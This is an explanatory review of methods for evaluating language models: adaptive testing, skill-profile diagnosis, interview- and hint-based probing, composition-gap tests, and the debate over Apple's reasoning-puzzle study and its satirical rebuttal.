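The adaptive test also seems to overstate its precision. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average size would be 0.08, but on WinoGrande and HellaSwag it was about twice that. One likely cause is that the test selects questions with a high estimated a, which favors questions whose a was overestimated by chance.

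Li and colleagues argue that ability estimates can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. Two models both answered 83.3% of WinoGrande correctly, but one had an estimated ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6, because the first did better on the hard questions and the second on the easy ones. In the two-parameter model, if two language models answer the same questions, their ability estimates depend only on the sum of the discrimination values (a) of the questions each got right. A hard question therefore counts for more only if it also discriminates better, as the harder ones did here.

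Ranking models by ability instead of accuracy moved 23% of them on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag by more than ten places, though ten places is a small shift in a list of thousands. The better evidence for ability scores is that they give more consistent rankings across tests. The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and on a separate set of elementary mathematics questions was 0.50 by accuracy and 0.74 by ability.

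### A medical test calibrated on students

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on a secret bank of 2,815 multiple-choice medical questions, calibrated on more than 40,000 Chinese medical students. Each model took both the full bank and an adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of about 0.3. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average and cut the average running time from almost seven hours to about eight minutes.

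Most of that saving comes from asking fewer questions rather than from choosing them well. In a simulation with a similar target, adaptive selection needed 58 questions on average and random selection needed 89, both a tiny part of the full bank.

The adaptive scores had a correlation of 0.988 with the full-bank scores and put all 38 models in the same order. The identical ranking is hard to believe because a dozen pairs of neighboring models differ by 0.01 or less on the full bank. With a standard error of 0.3, each pair would keep its order only about half the time. The two sets of scores also typically differ by 0.15, half the difference expected from that standard error. Sorting each column of scores separately would produce this pattern, so the published figures may contain a mistake.

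In a more independent check, the adaptive scores had a correlation of 0.83 with performance on open-ended medical questions, as graded by a language model. Models answered the adaptive test with only the letter of the chosen option, so the results can't show how a model reached its answer.

### Counting the length of the reasoning

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, add one feature of the reasoning trace, its length. Alongside a model of right and wrong answers, they use

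log T = ω − φτ + random error

T is the length of the trace, ω reflects how much reasoning the question usually prompts, and τ is the model's "speed". A faster model writes shorter traces, and φ determines how strongly speed affects trace length on a given question. Across more than 80 openly available models and four sets of competition problems, Xu and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between speed and ability, which means that more able models wrote longer traces.

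Xu and colleagues' method therefore treats a long trace as evidence of ability. This reduced the average error in predicting answers to held-out questions to 0.183, from 0.269 when they used only right and wrong answers.

The scoring rule can also rank a model above another that got more questions right. On the 2025 AIME, one Qwen model solved 15 problems and another solved 14, but the second wrote traces about 15% longer and ranked higher. Nobody checked whether the extra text contained better reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning, which often keeps repeating itself after reaching a correct answer, would get credit for the repetition. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models reason at length and still get hard problems wrong, which violates their assumption that length and ability are related in the same way for every model. A developer who knew the scoring rule could also train a model to write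 more.

### Old calibrations and leaked questions

An adaptive test depends on calibrations that go out of date as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues point out that any question unsolved by all 102 of their calibration models gets the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model will quickly reach these questions, and their difficulty ratings don't show which are harder. On ARC, a set of science questions, Li and colleagues found an average ability error of 0.126 when they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

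Calibrating on people avoids depending on old models, but the questions may still be too easy. The hardest question in the medical bank has a difficulty of 1.44, while OpenAI's o1 had an ability of 2.25. For a model that strong, a question with a = 1 and b = 0 provides about a third as much information as it does for an average student. o1 therefore needed 73 questions, while some models with an ability near 0 needed 23. The strongest current models would presumably need more. The order of difficulty may also be different for models than for students.

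Each leaked question affects the score more on a short test. On a test of 20 questions with a = 1.5 and b = 0, changing one wrong answer to a right one raises the estimated ability by roughly a divided by the total information, or 1.5/11.25 = 0.13. With a thousand such questions, the increase would be about 0.003. A short test won't necessarily contain a larger share of leaked questions, but its score depends more on whether one comes up. Leaks can also distort the calibration, since a hard question will look easy if many earlier models had memorized it.

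Always choosing the most informative question would also reuse the same few questions, which makes them more valuable to leak. One benefit of choosing at random from the top five, as Li and colleagues do, is less repetition. Keeping the question bank secret offers more protection, although testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. An adaptive test sends only 37 questions instead of 2,815.

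### When one ability isn't enough

A single score may be the best choice for ranking models. When Hofmann and colleagues estimated several abilities per benchmark for each model, the results got worse. But a developer can't tell from an ability score of 0.6 what the model needs to learn, and an efficient test may leave out the questions that would show this.

A question can have low discrimination for two reasons. Often the question is faulty. Hofmann and colleagues found that 100 random questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, contained 0.75 known labeling errors on average, while 100 adaptively chosen ones contained 0.01. But a question can also have low discrimination because it tests a skill that is unrelated to the rest. Suppose some weak models and some strong ones cross out shared digits when reducing fractions. Whether a model can reduce 13/34 would then be a poor indicator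 of its overall ability, and an adaptive test would rarely include that question. Before they began, Li and colleagues removed questions that were nearly unrelated to the total score.

An adaptive test may also fail to detect a strong model's basic mistakes, because it moves quickly to hard questions. In the medical study, Zheng and colleagues raise this problem and suggest adding a fixed set of safety and basic-knowledge questions that every model must pass.

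### Mapping questions to skills

A *cognitive diagnosis model* replaces the single ability with a list of skills that an examinee either has or lacks. It needs a table, called a Q-matrix, that lists the skills each question requires. Here is a small one for reducing fractions, where 1 marks a required skill.

| Question | Finding a common divisor | Dividing |
|---|---|---|
| What is the greatest common divisor of 36 and 84? | 1 | 0 |
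| What is 84 divided by 12? | 0 | 1 |
| What is 36/84 in lowest terms? | 1 | 1 |

In the simplest common version, known as DINA, the probability of a right answer is

P = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

where η is 1 if the examinee has every skill the question requires and 0 otherwise. An examinee with all the skills fails with probability s, the *slip* rate. One who lacks a skill still succeeds with probability g, the *guess* rate. Slips are wrong answers that conceal ability. Guesses are right answers without the skills, which would include reducing 16/64 by crossing out the sixes. The model estimates how common both are from patterns in the answers, without anyone reading a trace.

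Suppose s is 0.1, g is 0.2, and a language model gets only the second of the three questions right. If it can divide but can't find common divisors, the probability of these answers is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576. The probability is 0.128 if it has neither skill, 0.016 if it can only find divisors, and 0.009 if it has both. If all four cases were equally likely beforehand, there is now a 79% chance that the model can divide but can't find common divisors, which a total score of one out of three wouldn't show.

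*Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024), a study of physics tests, warns that errors in the Q-matrix may lead to wrong diagnoses. Experts usually build the matrix by hand, which *Curriculum Brain* (2026) describes as the main obstacle to using these models on a large scale.

### Skill profiles of language models

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, avoid most of the manual work. They sorted 903 of the hardest MATH problems into 28 groups by text similarity and had a language model help name the skill behind each group. They then used the answers of 2,765 models to revise the Q-matrix and estimate each model's skills. For a problem about finding the smallest distance from a parabola to the origin, the method identified only "range of functions" from the text, then added "solve equations"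 based on the answers.

The results show some specific weaknesses. DeepSeek models had an average mastery of 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 for vector operations. However, a model's average mastery across all the skills had a rank correlation of 0.96 with its plain accuracy, so the profiles add little to the overall ranking. The term "mastery" also overstates the models' ability. The average guess rate was 0.15, but the average slip rate was about one half, so a model with every required skill still failed about half the time. Either these models were very unreliable, or the problems required skills that weren't on the list.

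Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, had experts write three questions on each of 70 financial concepts and tested 30 models on them. They estimated mastery by a different method, which breaks the table of answers into a smaller number of underlying skills. One model with 63% accuracy mastered 40 concepts, while another with 84% mastered only 34. This can happen if the first model's right answers are concentrated in fewer concepts.

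But three questions per concept are too few to establish a weakness. A model with the same 80% chance of answering each question correctly would get all three right for about 36 of the 70 concepts and appear to have gaps in the other 34. Kuang and colleagues checked two of the gaps they found in Claude 3.5 and confirmed that it had failed all six questions on those two concepts. Outside experts mostly agreed on which concepts the questions tested, which supports the labels, but counting the wrong answers would have revealed the same two gaps.

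Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, applied a related method to 41 models and 22 medical fields, using questions from the same source as the adaptive medical test. For each model, they found the set of skills that would ideally produce answers closest to the model's real ones. Three models with similar totals had different profiles, but the method rated most models as having mastered 20 of the 22 fields, and none as having mastered liver disorders. It rated even the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B as having mastered at least 17. In the adaptive study, the same model answered only 32% of the full bank correctly, when guessing among five options would get 20%. A model that knew 17 fields of medicine would be unlikely to score so low, so "mastery" here probably doesn't mean what a hospital would take it to mean.

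A convincing test of a skill profile would be to write new questions on the supposed weakness and see whether the model fails them more often than its overall accuracy predicts. Kuang and colleagues report that their method reproduces 93.8% of the models' answers, but they appear to have fitted the method to those same answers.

An adaptive test could also choose its questions to tell skill profiles apart. If a model fails to reduce 36/84, the next question could be to find the greatest common divisor of 36 and 84. With the slip and guess rates above, a model that can find common divisors will get this right 90% of the time, compared with 20% for one that can't. All three studies of skill profiles, however, gave every model the same questions.

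## Follow-up questions and graded hints

An adaptive test picks each question from a bank, but a human examiner can also make one up in response to what a student has just said. If a student reduces 36/84 to 3/8, the examiner might ask where the 8 came from, or supply the common divisor, 12, and let the student try again. Researchers now question language models in similar ways. The replies can reveal abilities that weren't apparent from a model's first answer, as long as the examiner hasn't solved the problem for it.

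### Interviewing a model

In *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), one model interviews another. The interviewer has the reference solution but must not reveal it. It asks a question, grades both the answer and the reasoning, and gives feedback on any error it finds. The interviewed model can revise its answer twice, and then the interviewer asks a follow-up question. After a correct solution to a math problem, it asks for the rationale behind a step, such as how the model found someone's rate of water consumption per mile. After a wrong solution, it asks about whatever the model seems to have misunderstood. In general conversation, it may change a condition, for example by asking how many brothers David has if each of his sisters has two.

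The table shows the percentage of 316 reasoning questions that four of the models answered correctly before and after feedback from GPT-4o.

| Model | No feedback | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 83.2 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.8 | 75.9 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.5 | 30.4 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 15.5 | 38.9 | 50.9 |

DeepSeek-Math started 6 points behind Qwen2.5-Math and finished almost 17 points ahead, so the two models' first answers did not reliably predict how they would respond to feedback. Some of the gains may come from the extra attempts, though, because Kim and colleagues don't report a comparison in which the models were told only that their answers were wrong.

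Scores on MATH problems also rose, but because the feedback restored missing parts of the questions, which is weak evidence of a model's ability to correct itself. The interviewer had first rewritten each problem to stop models from reciting memorized answers, and it was instructed to remove information that the solution requires. One problem asks for the product of three whole numbers that the solver can work out from the coefficients 104, 468, 144 and 2006. The interviewer replaced these coefficients with x, y, z and w. Llama-3.1-70B guessed that all three whole numbers were 1, and got the right answer only once it was using the original coefficients, which presumably came from the interviewer.

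Asking for a rationale is a weak way to find false positives. GPT-4o answered 99% of the follow-up questions correctly after solving a MATH problem, but a model can justify an answer that it remembered. Changing a condition in the problem is a better check because the remembered answer is no longer correct. After failing a problem, GPT-4o answered only 17% of the follow-ups correctly, but those questions target its misunderstandings, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

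The interviewer also affects the result. Four authors checked samples of three interviewers' output and judged 85.8% of GPT-4o's feedback appropriate, compared with 73.5% for Llama-3.1-70B and 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. For follow-up questions, the figures were 93.8%, 85% and 62%. GPT-4o sometimes criticized correct work, repeated earlier feedback, or treated the reference solution as the only acceptable method. A model with an unusual but valid solution could therefore lose a round because of a mistaken objection. With Llama-3.1-8B as the interviewer, faulty feedback is common enough that a low final score could result from the interviewer's errors.

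### Arguing against the answer

A tester can also challenge an answer without knowing whether it is right. Abbasloo (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, does this in three stages, named after a scheme associated with the philosopher Hegel. A model gives an answer (the thesis), a second copy of the model argues against it (the antithesis), and the first copy reads the criticism and updates its answer (the synthesis). The method, SIEV, scores the model by

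score = p × (0.7 + 0.3d)

where p is the share of final answers that are correct, and d is the share of questions on which the critic's answer differs from the first one. The table gives the results for four of the 21 models on GSM8K, in percent.

| Model | First answer right | Critic disagrees | Final answer right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 81.4 | 82.0 | 77.5 |
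| o3-mini | 96.1 | 29.4 | 91.6 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 96.4 | 85.2 | 56.2 | 53.7 |

Abbasloo takes these drops as a sign that models with high accuracy may be replaying familiar patterns instead of reasoning. But the critic is told to challenge the answer even if it is correct, and on GSM8K the answer is nearly always correct. GPT-5-chat therefore gave up many right answers because of bad arguments. This is a serious weakness in a model that people argue with, but it doesn't show that the original reasoning was bad. The prompt also tells the model to "update your answer", which some models may take as an instruction to change it.

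A model that ignored all criticism would keep its first answers and finish with a higher accuracy than any of the four. SIEV partly guards against this by rewarding disagreement. However, o3-mini often declined to argue for a wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem, so it scored below GPT-5 despite having more correct final answers. Results also depended on the critic, as GPT-5's final accuracy was 5.4 to 14 points higher when other models wrote the criticism.

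A fairer test would separately report how often a model keeps a right answer after a bad objection and how often it corrects a wrong answer after a good one. Abbasloo describes a physics question on which GPT-5 kept its wrong answer even though the critic had the right one.

### Solving the parts but not the whole

Hints can help locate a failure in a multi-step problem. In 2022, Press and colleagues described a *compositionality gap*, in which a model answers both parts of a question correctly but not the whole. For instance, a model may know who wrote a book and when that author was born, yet give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples where a model can get from x to f(x) and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but not from x to g(f(x)).

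Unreliable steps can produce such a gap even if a model combines them correctly. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 20% of the time, and the tester allows eight attempts at each step and eight at the whole problem. The model has a 69% chance of solving each step at least once. But it gets both right in the same attempt only 4% of the time, so its chance of solving the whole problem at least once is 28%. *Composition Collapse* (2026) therefore requires that a model recall each fact consistently, which removes 15% to 44% of the cases that a simpler check would count.

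*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents OracleLadder, a test that deals with the problem differently by giving the model the answers to the steps. For each of 354 competition-style math problems, GPT-5.4 wrote a list of intermediate steps, or milestones, each with an answer that a program can check. It worked from the problem and its reference solution, without access to the tested models' work. For reducing 36/84, one step might be to find the greatest common divisor, with the answer 12. The last step stays hidden because its answer is also the answer to the whole problem.

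Each model attempts every step separately. It also attempts the whole problem with no help, with only the list of steps, and with both the steps and their answers. It gets eight attempts at each task, and one success counts as solving it. The combined results separate failures into five types. The table shows how many problems fell into each type for two of the six models.

| Solves every step alone? | Solves the whole problem | Type of failure | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
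|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Without help | None | 161 | 143 |
| Yes | With the list of steps | Roadmap gap | 33 | 25 |
| Yes | Only with the steps and their answers | Milestone-execution gap | 14 | 6 |
| Yes | Never | Composition gap | 118 | 125 |
| No | With either kind of help | Missing-milestone gap | 6 | 9 |
| No | Never | Capability gap | 22 | 46 |

A model with a roadmap gap can carry out the steps but didn't work out which ones to take. A model with a milestone-execution gap can do a step in isolation but not while solving the whole problem. A model with a composition gap fails even when given every listed step and answer. Composition gaps were the largest category of failure for all six models, covering 33% to 48% of the problems.

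Wang and colleagues chose the problems in a way that makes that share larger. From 2,000 problems, they kept those that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed eight times when given the whole problem, though it solved every step. Such a set will contain many apparent composition failures, at least for similar models. When they built sets from MATH-500 and AIME without requiring success on the steps, a related model, Qwen3-8B, had no composition gaps in 35 problems and one in 38. It could rarely solve every step, partly because the lists of steps were more than twice as long.

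DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest accuracy on a single attempt without help, 28.4%, compared with 25.7% for gpt-oss-20b. But over eight attempts without help, gpt-oss-20b solved 45.5% of the problems at least once, and DeepSeek solved 40.4%. With hints, gpt-oss-20b solved 27% of the problems it had failed, and DeepSeek solved 19%, which brought their totals to 60.5% and 51.7%. Much of gpt-oss-20b's final lead was therefore there before any hints. Some of the gains with hints may also be due to luck on the additional attempts.

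Wang and colleagues also used the test to compare two training runs that started from the same Qwen model. The runs raised its score on hard MATH problems by similar amounts, 20 and 18 points. After one run, the model could solve 30 more of the 354 problems without help, and after the other it could solve 20 more. The runs differed in their rewards, data and amount of computing, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

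### Controls with the wrong hints

A hint may help just because it makes the prompt longer or encourages the model to work in steps. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the list with steps from another problem, or with general advice to break the problem down and check each part. In another control, they kept the right steps but gave answers from other problems. The table shows how many problems two models solved. Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning turned off, attempted the 38 AIME problems, each of which it had already failed four times. One of the trained Qwen models attempted the main set.

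| Help | AIME (38 problems) | Main set (354 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 96 |
| Steps from another problem | 5 | 78 |
| General advice | 5 | 96 |
| Right steps | 17 | 123 |
| Right steps, wrong answers | 14 | 119 |
| Right steps, right answers | 15 | 140 |

Listing the right steps helped far more than listing general advice or the steps of another problem, so the content of the list matters. The pattern held for all six models on the main set. On MATH-500, the right steps raised the share of successful attempts from 10.0% to 37.9%, while neither of the other two lists helped.

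The answers to the steps mattered less. On AIME, the model did about as well without them, and wrong answers did little harm. It may have worked out the steps itself and ignored the supplied answers. On the main set, only three of the six models did better with right answers than with wrong ones by a statistically significant margin. Hints with wrong answers are a useful check because a model that simply copies them should do much worse.

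### What the composition gap contains

When Wang and colleagues audited their own results, GPT-5.5 reviewed the problems classed as composition gaps and flagged 22% to 29% of each model's as grading errors, such as a correct answer that the checking program couldn't read. Without these, composition gaps account for 24% to 37% of the problems. This correction is rough, because on 74 problems that Wang and colleagues also examined, their verdicts on grading errors agreed with GPT-5.5's only slightly more often than chance would predict.

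Two authors also read 100 of the problems that one of the trained Qwen models never solved, even with help. They attributed 50 failures to a missing step in the list, 26 to a defective reference answer, and 18 to a real failure to combine the steps. The other six problems were too hard or had an unclear step. If these proportions hold for all 189 problems that the model never solved, real composition failures account for about 34 of the 354 problems, or 10%, while the model's composition gap was 47%. The 10% could be too low, because the authors settled disagreements in favor of flaws in the data.

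But when the same model tried the 18 problems again, it solved 11 at least once, including 6 without any help. The model later became unavailable, so the authors gave the steps and their answers to Qwen3-8B and graded its solutions by hand. Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the 18 at least once. This suggests that the problems were solvable from the hints, though it doesn't show that the original model could have done the same. Five of the 18 had defective reference answers, and one of those five also had wrong answers to the steps.

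One problem clearly shows a composition failure. Qwen3-8B solved each of the two steps in all eight attempts. When given both answers, it still failed the whole problem eight times, giving an area of 5 or 65/4 instead of 19/4. gpt-oss-20b solved the same problem from the same hints in six of eight attempts. Models sometimes fail to combine steps they can perform, but the audit shows that 33% to 48% is a very unreliable estimate of how often this happens.

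The five labels also depend on who writes the steps. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, wrote new lists for 39 of the problems. gpt-oss-20b got the same label with both lists on 22 of them, all of which it had solved without help. None of its 12 composition gaps kept that label. Eleven became capability gaps, mainly because Inkling's lists had about three times as many steps and gpt-oss-20b had to solve every one. The effect of the hints was more stable. In a larger comparison of 53 problems, the two lists led to the same outcome, success or failure, on 83%.

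### When a hint supplies the ability

The controls show that the right steps helped because of the information in them, which came from GPT-5.4. About half of the steps in the main set are "key moves", the critical algebraic or geometric ideas in a solution. Qwen3-8B's 17 successes on AIME therefore show that it could follow a good plan, which its unaided score had not shown, but not that it could have found the plan itself.

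There is some evidence that models can find parts of the plan. Wang and colleagues searched four models' unaided attempts for the answers to the listed steps. Excluding answers already in the problem, they found a given answer in 9% to 13% of a model's attempts at that problem, compared with 1% to 2% of its attempts at other problems. The real rate may be higher because a model can write the same answer in another form.

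In a small trial with ten programming problems, the hints supplied much more of the solution. Qwen3-8B passed 6.5% of its attempts without help, 41.2% with a plan and descriptions of the helper functions, and 88.8% with the finished helper functions. In the last case, it mainly had to combine code that another model had written.

The most extreme hint contains the final answer. When Wang and colleagues first had a model fill in missing steps, all 47 of the repaired lists included a step that gave the answer to the whole problem. One list, for a problem about how long a man rode his bicycle, ended with a step that stated the possible riding times. Wang and colleagues discarded these repairs and wrote a stricter rule that a step's answer can't be equivalent to the final answer or leave only a trivial calculation. A program can check for equivalent answers, but a person may have to decide what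 is trivial.

Interviewers can leak answers too. In *JudgeAgent* (2025), an evaluator sees the correct answers and writes suggestions meant to ensure that the model gets the same questions right next time. The prompt doesn't forbid the evaluator from including the answers. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) bans hints that state the correct option or number. For questions about whether a statement about sports is plausible, it also bans the words "plausible" and "implausible". Even so, if a question has only two possible answers, a model that learns its first answer was wrong can infer the right one.

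A tester can reduce these problems by giving the least informative hint first and recording which hint was enough. Asking the model to check its work supplies no information about the problem, so a correction is good evidence that the model had the ability. The tester also needs to compare this result with a second unaided attempt, since the model might have succeeded without the hint. The tester could also give the model its own answers to the separate steps instead of the reference answers. If the model then solved the whole problem, it would have done the calculations itself, though the tester would still have chosen the steps.

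If a model reduces 36/84 correctly after being told that the common divisor is 12, the tester can then ask it to reduce 48/112 without a hint to see whether it can find a divisor by itself. Success on one new fraction could still be luck or imitation of the solved example, so the tester needs to try several and compare the results with the model's performance on similar fractions before it received any help.

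## When a low score hides ability

A model that fails a problem may still have the skill the problem tests. Hints can reveal the skill, but they can also supply it. Another approach is to look for something in the test that kept the model from showing the skill. The table gives four such causes for a model that knows how to reduce 36/84 to 3/7.

| Cause | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
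| Unrelated demand | The test wants the answer in an unfamiliar data format, and the model gets the format wrong | Ask the same question in a simpler format |
| Output limit | The model runs out of tokens before it writes the answer | Count unfinished answers and raise the limit |
| Strict matching | The model writes "three sevenths", but the grading program accepts only "3/7" | Have a person regrade the same answers |
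| Faulty question | The answer key says 4/7 | Solve the question independently |

Regrading gives the clearest evidence because the model's output stays the same. The other checks need more care, since a new format or a longer answer may change the task.

### Demands that have nothing to do with the skill

Developmental psychologists have long dealt with this problem. Infants of six to nine months look toward an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank call a challenge unrelated to the ability being tested a *task demand*. Task demands differ from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while turning the sums into word problems changes its task demands.

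Hu and Frank gave language models the same problems in more and less demanding formats. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the more demanding format, the model has to write the price of the coat. In the other, it passes if it gives the correct answer, $1.50, a higher probability than the tempting wrong answer, $3. For grammar, Hu and Frank either asked the model which of two sentences was better or compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences.

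The demanding formats lowered scores in all four areas tested: analogies, trick questions like the one about the coat, word prediction and grammar. The drop was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. Someone who compared a small model with a large one only in the demanding format would therefore overestimate the difference in what the two models know.

A higher score in an easier format doesn't always mean the model has hidden knowledge. Guessing between two answers is right half the time, but a model that has to write the answer, such as a price, will rarely guess it. Scores from the two formats are therefore comparable only after allowing for chance. The wrong options offered also affect scores. Hu and Frank cite a study in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing them, perhaps because the study's wrong options were especially tempting.

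In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that researchers readily question a model's successes but tend to take its failures at face value. They also argue that the same test can make different demands on people and on models. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

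Millière and Rathkopf describe two other obstacles. A model may not have enough computation. One experimental model had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars "because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of internal processing it preferred "jars", but after more rounds it preferred "glow sticks", the right answer. Memorized answers can also interfere with a general method. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2, can develop such a method and still give wrong answers because of this interference.

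A model can also pass a test without having the ability being tested, just as a student can by cheating. If it succeeds once the tester removes a demand, it may still be recalling the answer.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute over what a failure means began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models break down on large puzzles. The Apple team included several of the GSM-Symbolic researchers. They chose puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules, and used a simulator to check every move.

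| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves for size n | Size at which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers by sliding and jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
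| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models' traces became shorter, even though most were far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models don't develop general problem-solving abilities.

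"The Illusion of Thinking" also tested two of the puzzles with an algorithm in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. This is good evidence for Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm determines every move. It is weaker for Checker Jumping, where the model still had to search because the supplied algorithm tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends.

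### Did the models run out of room?

The most widely shared reply to Shojaee and colleagues was Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short "Comment" that Claude Opus mostly wrote. It argues that the puzzles tested models' ability to write out long answers rather than their reasoning. At about 10 tokens per move, a complete Tower of Hanoi solution takes 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so solutions to the largest puzzles exceeded the models' output limits. Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised version of their paper.

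But the length limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, because that solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. A corrected version of the Comment accepts this and suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short. It quotes one model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first error on eight disks typically came around move 40. If a model had only stopped early, its solution would be incomplete, but the moves it listed would be legal.

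Small slips are another possible explanation, because they add up over a long solution. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would solve 97% of five-disk puzzles but only 36% of ten-disk puzzles, even though it knew the method equally well for both. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell faster than this. It was nearly perfect on five disks. If that means 95%, the same error rate per move would give about 66% on eight disks, but its accuracy there was close to zero, so it must have made more errors per move on larger puzzles.

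Random sampling wasn't the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable next token, its accuracy on eight disks collapsed from the 18.2% it reached under ordinary sampling.

In the July 2025 replication *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the length explanation more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer wasn't the problem. The model still had to get all 255 moves right, so this doesn't show whether it lacked a plan or slipped while following one. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

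### Puzzles that nobody could solve

The Comment's strongest point concerns River Crossing. Apple's original test gave six or more pairs a boat for three people, and those puzzles have no solution. With a boat for two or three, the largest number of pairs that can cross is

n = 2k − 1

where k is the number of people the boat holds. That gives three pairs with a boat for two and five with a boat for three. A boat for four can take any number across. A simple program could have caught the mistake, since 12 people and a boat can be in at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements.

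Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They point out that the models they tested mostly failed even the solvable puzzle with three pairs. That result holds for those models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs in the replication.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give more prominence to Gemini's success with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That success is less impressive than it sounds, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the group can repeat this until everyone is over. No actor ever leaves their agent, so the rule that makes the puzzle hard never restricts a move. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that larger groups with the same boat are easier because they have more solutions, but by the rule they themselves cite, those groups have none.

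The Comment also identifies an unrelated demand in Blocks World, where it quotes Apple's prompt as asking for the *minimum* sequence of moves. A minimum sequence can be far harder to find than one that is merely valid, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. The prompt in Apple's revised paper doesn't contain the word "minimum".

### The joke and the serious reply

Lawsen later said the Comment was a joke and full of errors, The Decoder reported. In a passage reproduced by Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen says it was meant as "obvious satire" and admits to having "messed up". Many readers had taken it seriously. Shin (2025) presented it to a journal club as the work of Anthropic researchers, then published a correction. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, still cite it as evidence that models understand the puzzles they fail.

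In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus dismisses Lawsen's rebuttal because it was written as a joke, and he sees Apple's result as another example of models failing to generalize beyond their training data. But the River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable whether or not Lawsen was joking. The Comment's experiment deserves less trust. The Comment reports "very high accuracy" when several models were asked for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, but it gives no figures and says that too few trials were run.

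In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR argues that such programs should count. According to The Decoder's summary, Chan argues that a model that can explain the puzzle and write a program to solve it has a working understanding of it. Shorter traces may show good judgment if the model recognizes that writing out thousands of moves is a poor approach. Chan also asks why anyone should judge a model without the tools that ordinary chatbots have.

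Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a calculus exam. Software can integrate instantly, but the teacher wants to know whether the student can. The comparison is relevant if the goal is to test whether a model can carry out the steps, but not if the goal is to find out whether it can get a puzzle solved.

### How newer models do

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both handled River Crossing much better than the other models, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi.

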